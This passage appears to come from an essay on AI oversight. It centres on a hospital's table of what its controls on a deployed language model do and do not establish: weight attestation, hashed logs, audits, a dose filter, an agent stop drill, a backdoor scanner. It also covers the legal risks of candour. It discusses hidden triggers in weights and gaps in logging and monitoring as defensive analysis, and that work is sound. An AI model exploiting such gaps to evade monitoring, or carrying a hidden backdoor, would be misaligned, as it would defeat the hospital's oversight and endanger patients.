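| The server loaded the published gpt-oss-120b weights when it started on 1 September | A laboratory working for the regulator obtained a signed quote from the server's security chip, and the measured hash matched the published file | The chip's key is genuine, and nobody has opened the sealed case | Whether anyone changed the weights in memory later, or runs another copy | 1 December, or the next restart |
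| Nobody has changed a September log entry since its hash left the hospital | The regulator holds a hash for each hour of the month, and all 720 matched | The regulator never replaces a stored hash | Whether the entries were true when written, or include every request | 1 November |
| At least 99% of September's logged drafts match what the declared model produces from the logged requests (95% confidence) | An auditor re-ran 300 random entries and found no mismatch | The hospital could not predict the sample, and the test recognises a false entry | Whether the requests were real, or the drafts correct | 1 November |
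| The filter blocks at least 99% of drafts that give more than 40 mg of the listed drug (95% confidence) | It blocked all 300 test drafts | Real drafts resemble the test drafts, and all of them pass through the filter | Whether it would catch a wrong dose below 40 mg, or of another drug | 1 January, or any change to the prompt |
| The stop control can halt all 20 sessions of the agent within 30 seconds | In a drill on 15 September, the appointment system recorded the last action 24 seconds after the trigger | The agent has the same tools and number of sessions as in the drill | Whether staff would notice a fault, or could reverse earlier bookings | 15 October, or before the agent gets a new tool |
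| The weights probably contain no backdoor with a fixed response | A scanner that had found 36 of 41 such backdoors in tests found nothing | It works as well on this model as on the much smaller ones in those tests | Whether the model has another kind of hidden trigger, or one that the scanner missed | 1 April, or when a better scanner appears |

Each row makes a separate claim, so a good result for the weights can't hide a poor one for the log. Sokolov gets the same advantage by judging a machine and its action separately. Most rows also list an event that triggers an early review, because a new tool or a changed prompt can make the evidence obsolete long before the scheduled review date.

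The "not established" column also helps the board decide how to spend money. The hospital could pay someone to find missing log entries by checking the log against patients' files, but no test on the market would establish that the weights have no hidden trigger. The board can only decide whether to accept that risk and limit the harm, for instance by requiring a clinician to approve every letter.

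The same approach improves single sentences. "All AI use is logged" could become "Since 1 September, the proxy has logged the full text of every request it passed to the model. It does not record requests sent directly to the engine, and an administrator could alter an entry until its hash is sent outside the hospital, at most an hour after the entry is written."

The longer version is easier to prove wrong. Its first sentence is false if the technical team sends a known test request through the proxy and the request's text doesn't appear in the log. With the vague version, the hospital could reply that a line in the web server's access log counts as logging.

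### Legal risk and the cost of candour

The hospital's lawyers may not want it to sign such a page. If a patient died after a wrong dose of some other drug, the family's lawyer could use the page to show that the hospital knew its filter covered only one. Not signing is also risky, because emails and supplier documents may reveal the same knowledge, and a court might find a broad claim such as "monitored" misleading. But a lawyer could reasonably answer that the hospital should write less, leaving out both the broad claim and the detailed admission.

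Ansari draws on aviation research that supports separating accident reports from liability and keeping investigators independent of both operators and regulators. Without these protections, operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicise them. Ansari applies this lesson to reports of AI incidents, but legislators could extend it to statements of limits. A law could prevent courts from treating the hospital's page as an admission of fault, while leaving the log and the filter's settings available as evidence.

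Such a law could deprive patients of the clearest proof that the hospital knew of a danger and did nothing. Legislators could limit this harm by protecting the hospital only for weaknesses it had addressed, or formally reconsidered, by the review date. Where no such protection exists, liability is the strongest objection, because a hospital that follows cautious legal advice will disclose less than it knows.

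The hospital might also use the stated limits to shift blame. After an accident, it could say it had told clinicians that the filter covered only one drug. That defence is fair only if clinicians had the time and information to check the other doses themselves.

A board that reads six admissions of what its controls don't establish may decide not to pay for the controls. Someone could also misuse Ansari's results, by quoting the fifteen deployable mechanisms to argue that the problem is nearly solved, or the lack of any adequate defence against a state-level deployer to argue that controls are pointless. An ordinary log helps with the hospital's everyday problems, which are wrong files, crashed loggers and disputed letters. The statement therefore begins each row with what the control does support. The board should also see the prices, because some improvements, such as sending a hash outside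 every hour, cost very little.

Competition between suppliers is harder to deal with. If one company offers the hospital a "fully monitored" model and a rival supplies a table showing what has not been established about its own, the rival may lose the contract even if its product is better. The hospital can solve this by requiring every bidder to complete the same table and explain any empty cell in the "not established" column.
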